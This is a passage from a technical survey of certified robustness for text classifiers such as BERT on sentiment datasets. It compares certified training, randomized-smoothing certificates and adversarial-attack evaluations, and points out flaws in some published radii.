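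The exhaustive checks on SST provide better evidence. In Huang and colleagues' synonym experiment, adversarial training raised the share of robust sentences by 4.8 points without reducing standard accuracy. Certified training added another 1.9 points but lowered standard accuracy by 3.3 points compared with adversarial training. ARC-Tran's results follow the same pattern. Adding HotFlip variants raised the share of robust sentences by 7.9 points and lowered standard accuracy by 0.1 points. Certified training then added 1.5 points of robustness and lowered accuracy by another 0.6. For small synonym sets, most of the robustness gain therefore comes with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the loss comes from making the robustness provable with intervals.

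For typos, however, adversarial training preserved accuracy but left the model robust on only 25.8% of the sentences, compared with 73.1% after certified training. Certified training's 5.6-point loss of accuracy might be unavoidable when a model must be robust to so many variants, or it might come from the use of intervals. It is unclear which, because no other method in the experiment reached similar robustness.

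Xu and colleagues improved standard and verified accuracy at the same time on CIFAR-10 images, which would be impossible if today's models had reached an unavoidable limit. Using linear bounds during part of the training raised a convolutional network's standard accuracy from 42.1% to 46.3% and its verified accuracy from 30.4% to 33.4%. They verified both networks with IBP, so the gain came from better weights rather than a tighter final check. On SST, the same change improved only verified accuracy, by less than a percentage point.

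Making the network larger does not seem to be enough to recover the lost accuracy. Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, below the 89% that the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews. Adding layers or widening them did not fix this, but they suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. The two-neuron example is consistent with their explanation, since extra neurons do not help if the loss penalises the way they would have to work together.

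The evidence therefore suggests that certified training loses accuracy mainly because of loose bounds and imperfect training, at least for synonym replacement. It does not show that this loss can be eliminated. No deterministic method in these studies combines the full accuracy of ordinary training with a high verified accuracy.

BERT-base has a standard accuracy of 93.5% on SST, 16.1 points above the verified accuracy of Xu and colleagues' transformer. Most of this gap, 11.5 points, is the difference between BERT-base and the small transformer after ordinary training. Certified training lowers the small transformer's standard accuracy by another 3.5 points, and the remaining 1.1 points are correct predictions without a robustness proof. A larger, pretrained model might recover much of the 11.5 points, but it would also be so deep that IBP would no longer give useful bounds.

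## Randomized smoothing: statistical certificates for full-size BERT

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a sentence and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change to the sentence can reverse it. This guarantee holds regardless of the network's internals, so the method doesn't need to carry bounds through the network and can certify models as large as BERT-base.

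The method uses a base classifier, which is an ordinary network such as a fine-tuned BERT, and a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to the altered copies of the input. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

### The guarantee for Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for normally distributed noise. Write all the embeddings of a sentence as one long vector x, and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. Suppose the base classifier labels at least a share p of the noisy copies positive, where p is above one half. An adversary then shifts x by a vector δ of length ‖δ‖. The lowest share of positive votes that can remain follows in four steps:

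1. The shift changes the distribution of the copies only along the direction of δ. Along that direction, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The base classifier that loses the most votes is one that answers "positive" on exactly those copies that the shift makes rarest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that *UniCR* (2022) restates for this purpose, these copies fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
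3. For that side to contain a share p of the copies, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.
4. The shift brings x closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the remaining share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified ℓ2 radius. BERT's real decision boundary is not flat, but no classifier with the same p can lose more votes than this worst case.

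Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "positive". Then p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.15. At least 90% of the votes are still positive after a shift of 0.5, and at least 61% after a shift of 1.0.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius is at most 2.5σ. A much larger radius therefore needs more noise.

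But the noise is already far larger than the perturbations it protects against. BERT-base has 768 entries per position, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves each word's vector by about 14. Across a 32-position sentence, the total shift is about 78, while the certificate covers a total shift of 1.15. The base classifier therefore has to work on very badly damaged text to certify even a small radius.

### Random edits in place of Gaussian noise

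Most smoothing methods for text alter words instead of vectors, and one rule explains several of them. Compare the random copies of the original sentence with those of an edited sentence. If the two distributions overlap in all but a share q, the edit can change the vote by at most q. With two classes, the label is safe if

p − q > 0.5.

The methods differ in how they alter the text, which determines q and the kind of edit the certificate covers.

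*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces every word. The adversary may swap a word for any member of its synonym set, while the method draws with equal probability from the word's perturbation set, a larger set of up to 100 related words. If the adversary replaces a word with a synonym, the method draws from the synonym's perturbation set instead. The more the perturbation sets of the original word and the synonym overlap, the less the adversary gains.

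In an invented example, three words in a sentence have synonyms, with worst-case overlaps of 95%, 90% and 90%. The copies overlap by 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77, so q is 0.23 and the true vote share must exceed 73%. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 copies and allow a 1% chance of error, which raises the required share in the sample to about 75%.

SAFER reports results on IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews, but not on SST. With BERT as the base classifier, 87.35% of 1,250 IMDB reviews were correctly classified and certified against any number of synonym replacements. Ordinary BERT had a standard accuracy of 91%. On Amazon, where the model has to choose among five labels, a convolutional network reached only 24.9% certified accuracy.

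The size of the perturbation set controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. These figures are for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Largest perturbation set | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the gap between the two accuracies shrinks from 23 points to about 2. But smoothing over larger sets also replaces words with less closely related ones, so the classifier loses the information it needs.

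### Masking words, and a problem with the published radii

SAFER's certificate doesn't cover replacement words outside its synonym lists. RanMASK, the method of Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, needs no lists. It replaces a fixed share of the words with BERT's mask token, and its certificate is meant to cover any change to a limited number of words, including misspellings.

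If a copy hides every changed word, it is identical to a copy of the original sentence. For a sentence of h words of which k stay visible, the share of copies that show at least one of d changed words is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. With 20 words and 80% masking, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word and 0.37 for two. For three it is 0.51, too large for any certificate.

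Zeng and colleagues evaluated RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, on 1,000 SST test sentences. They drew 1,000 copies to predict each label and 5,000 to certify it, at 95% confidence. Without masking, RoBERTa's standard accuracy was about 94%. The last column gives the published median, which is the largest number of changed words for which at least half of all sentences are correctly classified and certified.

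| Share of words masked | Standard accuracy | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.4% | 1 word |
| 40% | 91.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 84.3% | 1 word |
| 70% | 83.3% | 2 words |
| 80% | 81.4% | 2 words |
| 90% | 49.6% | none |

The first two rows cannot be right. At 20% masking, a changed word is visible in 80% of the copies, and an adversary who flips the predictions on all of those copies wins the vote. Certifying robustness to a one-word change requires masking more than half of the words.

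The published pseudocode may explain this, because it raises the number of changed words until the check fails and then returns that number, which is one too many. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, Zeng and colleagues report medians of 3, 5 and 5 words at 80%, 90% and 95% masking. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) trained their own RanMASK models in *CERT-ED* and found 2, 4 and 4, each one word lower, which is consistent with this error. If the same error affects the SST results, the true medians are one word at 70% and 80% masking and zero at 60% and below.

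The rule itself is a second problem. Zeng and colleagues certify a sentence if p − βΔ exceeds 0.5, where β is the share of correct labels among the copies that show a changed word. This refinement is valid if β is known for the words the adversary picks. They set β equal to p after finding that the two are close when averaged over randomly chosen words, but an adversary does not choose words at random.

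Suppose a sentence depends heavily on the word "love", and 70% of the words are masked. The classifier is right in every copy that shows "love" and in 65% of the others. Then p is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755, and the approximate rule gives 0.755 − 0.755 × 0.3 = 0.53, which is high enough for a certificate. But if the adversary replaces "love" with "hate" and flips the prediction in every copy that shows the word, only 45.5% of the votes remain correct. Setting β to 1 avoids this error but gives smaller radii.

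### Deleting words

Inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only replacements. CERT-ED therefore deletes each word independently with a fixed probability, which gives a certificate for edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. In the two-class case, r edits of any kind can change the vote by at most

q = 1 − (deletion probability)ʳ.

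At a deletion probability of 90%, two edits give q = 0.19, so the vote share must exceed 69%. For three edits it must exceed 77%, and seven edits are impossible to certify.

Huang and colleagues (not the groups of that name in earlier sections) used RoBERTa-base with 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, at 95% confidence. They tested five datasets, including IMDB and AG News but not SST. The IMDB results cover all 25,000 test reviews:

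| Deletion probability | Standard accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 93.5% | none |
| 50% | 94.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 93.2% | 1 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68.0% | 6 |

Certifying robustness to one edit lowers accuracy by almost nothing, and certifying a second lowers it by about five more points. The reviews average 231 words, so these certificates cover changes to only about 1% of a typical review.

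### Different noise for different operations

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each of four operations. It smooths BERT-base, using 100 noisy copies of each text to pick the label and 100,000 to certify it at 99.9% confidence. The datasets are AG News, Amazon and IMDB, again without SST. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews, where ordinary BERT has a standard accuracy of 91.5%.

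| Operation | Noise | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | synonyms, with closer ones more likely | 89.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering | shuffling within groups of words | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise plus a full shuffle | 90.8% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| Deletion | blanking out words plus a full shuffle | 91.4% | 90.2% | 89.2% |

These percentages come without a radius, so they are probably the shares of inputs certified for some positive amount of change, however small. Zhang and colleagues separately plot how the certified share falls as the radius grows, and the curves reach zero at a limit set by the noise.

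For synonyms, the radius is the total number of steps an adversary can move down the words' synonym lists, which are ordered by similarity. With a radius of 200, an adversary can replace each word of a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms. Even a unanimous vote certifies only about 89 steps at the lowest noise level, fewer than one for every two words of an average IMDB review, and about 444 at the highest. SAFER's certificate doesn't limit the total number of steps, so the 89.6% here and SAFER's 87.35% measure different things.

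The insertion certificate uses the Gaussian radius derived above, with σ between 0.5 and 1.5. To show what a radius of 2 means in words, Zhang and colleagues measured distances between BERT's embeddings. That radius covers about 53% of random choices among a word's five nearest neighbours and 11% among its fifty nearest. When BERT was trained directly on IMDB at σ = 1.5, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Starting from a model already trained with σ = 0.1 raised accuracy to 84%.

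Inserting a word also moves the words after it, and the certificate holds only if the total distance that words move is within its radius. In a 43-word text without padding, a new first word pushes 42 words back by one place each, and the method counts the new word itself as moving 42 places. The total is 84, but the radius can never exceed 43. Huang and colleagues show that Text-CRS therefore cannot guarantee robustness to one arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words that fills the input. It can still cover edits near the end.

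### Why short sentiment sentences lose the most

To certify d changed words, a masking method must hide all of them in more than half of its masked copies of the text. This requires masking more than about 71% of the words for two changes and 87% for five, regardless of length. At 87%, a 231-word review keeps about 30 words and a 20-word sentence keeps two or three. In SST's test set, 58% of sentences have at most 20 words.

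| Share of words masked | SST | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 94% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 49.6% | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| 95% | not tested | 88.9% | 50.0% |

The SST figures come from Zeng and colleagues and the others from Huang and colleagues. At 80% masking, accuracy drops by about 13 points on SST and by 3 on IMDB.

Length only partly explains the loss of accuracy, because accuracy falls less on AG News articles, which average 38 words, than on the much longer film reviews. Zeng and colleagues point out that sentiment often depends on a few words, while a news article contains many clues to its topic. If a sentence has one telling word, 90% masking leaves it visible in one copy out of ten. With 20 such words, at least one remains visible in about 88% of the copies.

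Masking doesn't always work better on longer texts. In the shortest quarter of IMDB reviews, 90% masking lowers accuracy by 5.2 points, and in the longest quarter by 7.6. With deletion, the loss shrinks from 5.8 points in the shortest quarter to 2.2 in the longest. Huang and colleagues suspect that large numbers of mask tokens make the model less accurate.

Some of the loss is unavoidable for certificates against arbitrary word changes, because replacing one word can turn "a delightful film" into "a dreadful film" and change the correct label.

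### Word substitutions in large language models

Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models that outsiders can query but not inspect. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies it to ChatGPT-3.5. The method uses a language model to shorten the input to its most important words, then makes 1,000 copies with randomly chosen words replaced by synonyms. It keeps the largest cluster of copies with similar meanings and takes a vote among ChatGPT's answers for those copies.

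On SST, CluCERT's average radius at 95% confidence is 1.58 words, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK and 1.38 for SelfDenoise, an earlier method that has a language model fill in masked words. Without the clustering step, CluCERT reaches 1.51. Standard accuracy on SST is 91.0%, but Wang and colleagues measured it on another model, Vicuna, so it does not measure how much accuracy ChatGPT-3.5 loses in exchange for its certificates.

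It is doubtful that these radii are certificates. CluCERT uses RanMASK's Δ, which assumes that a hidden word has no influence on the copy, but it fills the gap with a synonym of that word. In the paper's example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes a model's prediction from positive to mixed. After this replacement, the gap would be filled with synonyms of "polite", so the two sentences would produce different copies even where the changed word is hidden. The true q can therefore be larger than Δ, but CluCERT multiplies Δ by a stability factor of at most 1, which cannot increase it.

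The other steps raise similar doubts. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an edit to the original sentence may alter which words remain after shortening. An edit may also alter which copies the clustering step discards before the vote. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering increases the computed radius if it shifts votes towards the leading label, but this does not prove that the larger radius is valid.

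### How the guarantee differs from a deterministic proof

A verifier such as CROWN-BaF proves a property of the network itself, whereas a smoothing certificate applies only to the vote and leaves the base classifier as fragile as before. When Ye and colleagues attacked ordinary BERT on IMDB, its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. To get SAFER's 87.35%, a user has to run the vote for every review.

The guarantee also has a stated chance of being wrong. If a method certified all 1,821 SST test sentences at 95% confidence each, its guarantee would allow up to 91 false certificates on average. At 99.9% confidence, it would allow fewer than two. Most errors would occur where the vote barely passes the threshold.

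This is still much stronger than the sampled estimates for BERT-tiny and GPT-2 described earlier, because smoothing estimates a share of copies instead of a maximum. The error of an estimated share follows a known distribution that does not depend on the network.

Randomized smoothing runs the network thousands of times per text. Counting both prediction and certification, CERT-ED needs 5,000 runs and Text-CRS 100,100. On an A100 graphics card, Huang and colleagues took 3.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK. RanMASK is slower because its masked copies keep their full length. Certifying all 25,000 test reviews would take 23 and 93 hours, respectively. This is fast compared with the gradient-based version of BuFFeT, which can take many minutes to verify a single word. But even an uncertified prediction takes 1,000 runs with CERT-ED, compared with one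 for ordinary BERT.

### Which comparisons are fair

Certificates from the word-based methods are largely not comparable with certificates for balls around an embedding. A RanMASK certificate for one word covers every replacement in the vocabulary but none of the vectors in between, while a small ball contains infinitely many vectors but may contain no other word. Neither certificate implies the other, and a radius of "two words" has no equivalent in ε.

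Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball and has one advantage in this comparison: its radius limits the combined change to the whole sentence, so the ball also covers any change of that size to a single word. On the same embeddings, a smoothing radius of 1.15 would imply a one-word radius of at least 1.15. But this number cannot be compared with CROWN-BaF's published radii, because those come from networks with differently scaled embeddings. A fair test would run both methods on the same small transformer and also report the smoothed version's standard accuracy.

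Ye and colleagues compare the verified accuracy of IBP and SAFER on IMDB. The results are directly comparable because the adversary can replace every word in both cases, using the same synonym sets. A convolutional network reaches 79.7% when trained with IBP and 81.2% with SAFER, a difference of about 18 reviews out of 1,250. Using SAFER with BERT, which IBP cannot handle, adds another 6.2 points. Most of smoothing's advantage in this experiment therefore comes from its ability to use a better base model.

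Certificates for different kinds of edits can be compared if one covers every text that the other covers. A CERT-ED certificate for two edits covers every text that a RanMASK certificate for two replacements does, and more, so CERT-ED gives the stronger guarantee at an equal radius. Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers. For the median IMDB review at 90% noise, both counts are on the order of 10¹⁴, but CERT-ED's is at least three times as large.

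On SST, no such comparison with certified training is possible yet, because the available results cover different attacks. Xu and colleagues' small transformer has 77.4% verified accuracy against up to six synonym substitutions from fixed lists. RanMASK, after correction, certifies about half the sentences against a change of one word to any other, and this result still relies on the doubtful value of β. Running SAFER with BERT on SST, using Xu and colleagues' synonym lists, would show how much a full-size model gains.

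## Attacks and enumeration: how loose the bounds are and what the certified region contains

A sentence's true robust radius lies between its certified radius and the smallest distance at which an attack has changed its label. The gap between these two bounds limits how much a better verifier could raise the certified radius. If the certified radius is 0.2, a better verifier could add at most 0.05 when an attack succeeds at 0.25, but up to 1.8 when the closest successful attack is at 2.0.

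### The nearest word that changes the label

Shi and colleagues got their upper bounds by enumeration. They tried every word in the vocabulary at one position in a sentence and recorded the distance to the closest word that changed the predicted label. The table gives the average distance under the ℓ2 norm, followed by CROWN-BaF's certified radius as a share of the distance under each norm.

| Dataset | Layers | Nearest label-changing word, ℓ2 | Certified share, ℓ2 | Certified share, ℓ1 | Certified share, ℓ∞ |
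|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 69% | 30% | 32% |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 50% | 24% | 23% |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 29% | 13% | 13% |
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 48% | 13% | 27% |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 14% | 3% | 8% |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 7% | 2% | 3% |

These shares apply only to models whose layer normalization leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With standard normalization, the ℓ2 share for the one-layer SST model is about 0.08%.

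Shi and colleagues call the gap reasonable because, in earlier work, attacks on feed-forward networks gave upper bounds roughly ten times as large as the certified radii. Every ℓ2 result except the one for the three-layer Yelp model has a smaller gap than that.

Enumeration is practical only for one position. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, checking one position takes 30,000 runs of the classifier and checking two takes 900 million. A 16-word sentence has 120 pairs of positions, so checking them all takes 108 billion runs. Shi and colleagues therefore give no upper bounds for their two-word radii.

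### Why the gap is not all slack

The true robust radius can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest label-changing word, because the vocabulary is a sparse set of points and the worst perturbation usually falls between them. Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional word vectors (u, v), the original word is at (0, 0), and the margin is 1 − 2u. The label changes once u exceeds 0.5, so the true radius is 0.5. If the nearest word beyond that boundary is at (0.6, 0.8), enumeration gives an upper bound of 1.0. A certified radius of 0.4 is then only 40% of the upper bound but 80% of the true radius.

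The effect can be stronger with 256 entries. If the margin is roughly linear, the true radius equals the distance to a word on the boundary multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the word's direction and the steepest direction. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.06. So even the 7% for the three-layer Yelp model could in principle come from a verifier with exact bounds.

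That extreme case is unlikely. In the one-layer SST model, the true radius is at least 69% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, so some words there lie close to the steepest direction. DeepT also certifies larger radii on deep networks, which shows that CROWN-BaF's bounds are looser than necessary. But DeepT's radii were only 1.4 times as large on Yelp at three layers, and the same factor here would raise the 7% to about 10%. Enumeration cannot show how much of the remaining gap a better verifier could close.

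The lower shares under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are even weaker evidence that the bounds are loose. In the one-layer SST model, the nearest label-changing word is 8.849 away under ℓ1, 0.658 under ℓ2 and 0.111 under ℓ∞. The ℓ1 distance is about 13 times the ℓ2 distance, close to the maximum of 16 for 256 entries, so replacing a word changes nearly all the entries by moderate amounts. An ℓ1 adversary does best by putting the whole change into the most sensitive entry, and an ℓ∞ adversary does best by moving every entry by the full ε. Replacing a word does neither, so the gap would be wide under both norms even with a perfect verifier.

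The choice of norm also affects how many real words a certificate covers. If other word replacements have similar ratios between their ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, the one-layer model's ℓ1 radius of 2.689 covers words up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.20, and its ℓ∞ radius covers words up to about 0.21. The ℓ2 radius is 0.454, so for word replacements the ℓ2 certificate would reach more than twice as far.

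Shi and colleagues also used the enumeration distances to rank words by importance. The words ranked most important, those with the closest label-changing replacement, had an average distance from neutral of 0.45 on SST's sentiment scale, and those ranked least important had an average of 0.24. In the earlier ranking by certified radius, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. The certified radius is therefore the better guide to a word's importance, at least in a one-layer model. The enumeration distance depends partly on where other vocabulary words lie.

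### Attacks that ignore the vocabulary

A gradient attack can find the points between words. Projected gradient descent, the standard version, starts inside the perturbation region and repeatedly moves the embedding a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a step leaves the region, the attack moves the embedding back to a nearby point inside it before continuing. In the two-entry example, the attack would move along u and find a label change just beyond 0.5 instead of at 1.0.

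Running this attack on the models that Shi and colleagues verified would narrow the range for the true radius. If it succeeded at 0.2 on the three-layer SST model, the certified radius of 0.173 would be nearly tight. If it failed at every radius up to 0.5, the certified radius would probably be less than half the true one, although a failed attack doesn't prove that no label-changing perturbation exists. The exact method of Liao and colleagues would give the true radius by finding the smallest label-changing perturbation, but it handles only much smaller networks.

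The BERT-tiny experiment described earlier paired an embedding attack with certificates, and their results differed by at most three percentage points. The certificates depend on a sampled remainder, so the small gap is less impressive than it would be for a sound verifier.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) pairs a certificate with an attack on full-size BERT. It is mainly about compilers that turn trained networks into faster code, but one experiment uses BERT-base and DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, on SST. The perturbation replaces each word, with probability p, with one of its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space, and a greedy attack searches the same set of replacements. The experiment tests whether the certificate and the attack rank sentences in the same order.

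The certificate in this experiment allows a small share of random variants to change the label, so it does not rule out a successful attack. In a 20-word sentence with p = 0.1, the chance of drawing one particular variant with two replaced words is 0.01² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 1.5 in 100,000. A single such variant that changes the label therefore barely affects the random test, even though it is what an attacker looks for.

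### Which words lie inside the ball

The regions that Zhang and colleagues tested around BERT-tiny's word vectors are too small to contain a second word. For 90% of vocabulary entries, the nearest neighbour is at least 0.072 away under the ℓ∞ norm, which is 36 times the largest ε in the label experiment.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their perturbations represent gradient-based attacks and prompt tuning, in which someone optimises the input vectors directly. This is a threat if an attacker can feed vectors to the model. Someone who can only type a review into a website cannot submit vectors that lie between those of actual words.

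A larger ball may contain real words, but they need not be synonyms. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often share contexts. In the invented review "The performances are uniformly good", a close neighbour of "good" could be "bad", which reverses the correct label. If a certified ball around "good" contained "bad", the certificate would prove that the classifier wrongly labels "The performances are uniformly bad" as positive, so increasing the certified radius far enough to include such words would mean a worse classifier.

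The enumeration results have the same ambiguity. If the nearest word to "good" that changes the label is "bad", the classifier is right to change its answer. The upper bound then reflects a correct distinction between the two words, and no verifier should be able to exceed it.

Liu and colleagues write that certified robustness within ε can relieve concern about any synonym substitution attack "within this region". That is correct if the synonym's vector is within ε of the original under the same norm, the replacement changes only the positions that the certificate covers, and the number of word pieces stays the same. The certificate does not cover synonyms farther than ε from the original. A certificate for one position also does not cover replacing two words at once, even if both synonyms are close to the originals.

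For single-word replacements, it is easier to run the classifier on each synonym than to compute a certified radius. Checking whether synonyms lie inside the ball already requires a list of them, and running the classifier on that list also covers synonyms outside the ball. With eight synonyms for each of 32 words, this takes 256 runs. BuFFeT's gradient-based version takes about 16 minutes to find the radius for one position of a six-layer model. Certificates become more useful when many words can change at once and there are too many combinations to test.

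### Regions built from sentences

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how many real sentences a certified region contains. They use "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences. Their classifier is a small feed-forward network, much simpler than a transformer. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns the whole sentence into one vector, and the network classifies a 30-entry version of that vector. The certificates cover only the feed-forward network.

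The experiments use two datasets instead of SST. One consists of questions such as "Are you a robot?" mixed with other sentences, and the other of medical and non-medical queries. Casadio and colleagues generated edited versions of the sentences with typos, deleted words, changed tenses and, for the medical data, machine-written rephrasings. They then counted how many of these fell inside regions of different shapes:

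- Cubes let every entry of a sentence's vector move by up to ε.
- Shaped boxes are the smallest boxes that hold a sentence and a handful of its edited versions, after a rotation that makes them fit more closely.

In the table, the verified share for the smallest cubes comes from ERAN, a verifier based on relaxation. The other verified shares come from Marabou, a complete verifier that builds on Reluplex. The last column is the product of the two shares, an estimate of what fraction of edited sentences lie inside a verified region.

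| Dataset | Region | Regions verified | Edited sentences inside | Estimated share inside a verified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 1.7% |
| Robot questions | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% | 0.7% |
| Robot questions | boxes around word edits | 11.69% | 47.67% | 5.6% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 37.96% | 28.49% | 10.8% |
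| Medical | boxes around rephrasings | 61.57% | 28.74% | 17.7% |

On the medical data, nearly 98% of the smallest cubes are verified, but together they contain only ten of the 11,209 edited sentences. Casadio and colleagues call such results mathematically sound but "pragmatically useless".

Shaped boxes do better than cubes on both datasets. The medical boxes have about 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes, yet Marabou verifies more of them. Their advantage therefore comes from extending in the directions that rephrasing moves a sentence.

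The 47.67% for robot questions counts sentences inside any box, although nearly nine in ten boxes were not verified. The 5.6% estimate corrects for this, but assumes that verified boxes contain as many sentences on average as the others. Some of the overlap is also expected, because the test sentences include the same kinds of word edits that Casadio and colleagues used to build the boxes.

Adversarial training on the boxes raised the verified share of robot questions from 11.69% to 45.12% for boxes around word edits, and the share for medical rephrasings from 61.57% to 82.24%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. Adding edited sentences to the ordinary training data was much less effective, and it lowered the verified share for medical rephrasings to 38.22%.

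These percentages do not carry over to BERT classifiers on SST, where the perturbation applies to individual word vectors and the verifier has to handle attention. The trade-off still applies, because smaller regions are easier to certify but contain fewer sentences. BERT-tiny's certified balls are an extreme example, since they contain no replacement words.

### Synonym sets and the labels they assume

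Synonym sets avoid empty regions because they start from real words. They usually contain a word's nearest neighbours among specially adjusted word vectors, and a language model may remove neighbours that do not fit the sentence.

Huang and colleagues describe counter-fitting, which starts from GloVe word vectors and uses word pairs from the paraphrase database PPDB and the dictionary WordNet to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

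A filtered synonym list can still contain words that change the sentiment. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) lists replacements for "fantastic" chosen with counter-fitted vectors and filtered with BERT. Most keep the sentiment, such as "wonderful" and "excellent", but the list also includes "unbelievable", and "The plot is unbelievable" may be a complaint.

Whether a replacement is valid also depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another, although both words express approval in a film review. They negate the robot questions, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about the speaker's identity. They leave negation out for the medical queries, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". In sentiment classification, negation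 would often reverse the label.

Language models that rewrite whole sentences make similar mistakes. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If a verified region contained this sentence, the classifier would be guaranteed to give it the wrong label.

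One bad replacement can affect many variants. In the earlier example of ten words with four options each, each replacement appears in a quarter of the variants, or 262,144 sentences. If the replacement is bad, a certificate for the full set guarantees the original label for all of these sentences, even though that label may be wrong for many of them.

Verified accuracy assumes that the original label is correct for every variant, so it doesn't account for replacements that change a sentence's sentiment. A verified accuracy of 77.4% on SST measures how consistently a classifier keeps the original labels across the synonym sets. It equals accuracy on the edited sentences only if the replacements preserve their sentiment, which human readers would have to check. Casadio and colleagues recommend human evaluation and automatic similarity measures as ways to improve generated sentences.

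### Accuracy under attack and verified accuracy

Many defences against word substitution report accuracy under attack instead of certificates. ART, by Bouri and colleagues, is a strong recent example. During training, it computes upper limits on how quickly each output of an attention layer can change with each input entry, and adds the sum of these limits to the loss. An epoch on IMDB takes 4.52 minutes with ART, compared with 4.48 for ordinary BERT and 49.53 for FreeLB++, a method that trains on perturbed embeddings.

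The table gives results for BERT-base on IMDB. For the attacks, Bouri and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen test reviews.

| Training | Standard accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacements, and TextBugger can also alter spelling. ART makes all three attacks much less successful with almost no loss of standard accuracy.

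These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a review that survives an attack may still have a label-changing variant that the attack did not try. ART's accuracy against an adversary who can use all three attacks is at most 72.9%, the lowest of the three results. It could be as low as 52.7% if the attacks succeed on entirely different reviews. A stronger attack could lower it further, and these experiments provide no lower bound. In the earlier typo experiment on SST, checking every variant instead of running an attack lowered one network's measured robust accuracy by 49 percentage points.

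Verified accuracy applies only to the edits in its stated set. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with SAFER, while Bouri and colleagues report 39.5% accuracy for SAFER under TextFooler. Both results can be correct, since TextFooler may choose words outside SAFER's synonym lists. Differences in how the two groups ran the model may also contribute to the gap.

The ART paper also reports "certified accuracy" under ℓ2 perturbations of the embeddings. Bouri and colleagues define this as the share of predictions that stay the same, so it includes wrong ones. On IMDB it is 99.4% at ε = 0.1 and 93.8% at ε = 1.0, and both figures can exceed the model's standard accuracy of 91.9% because wrong predictions count.

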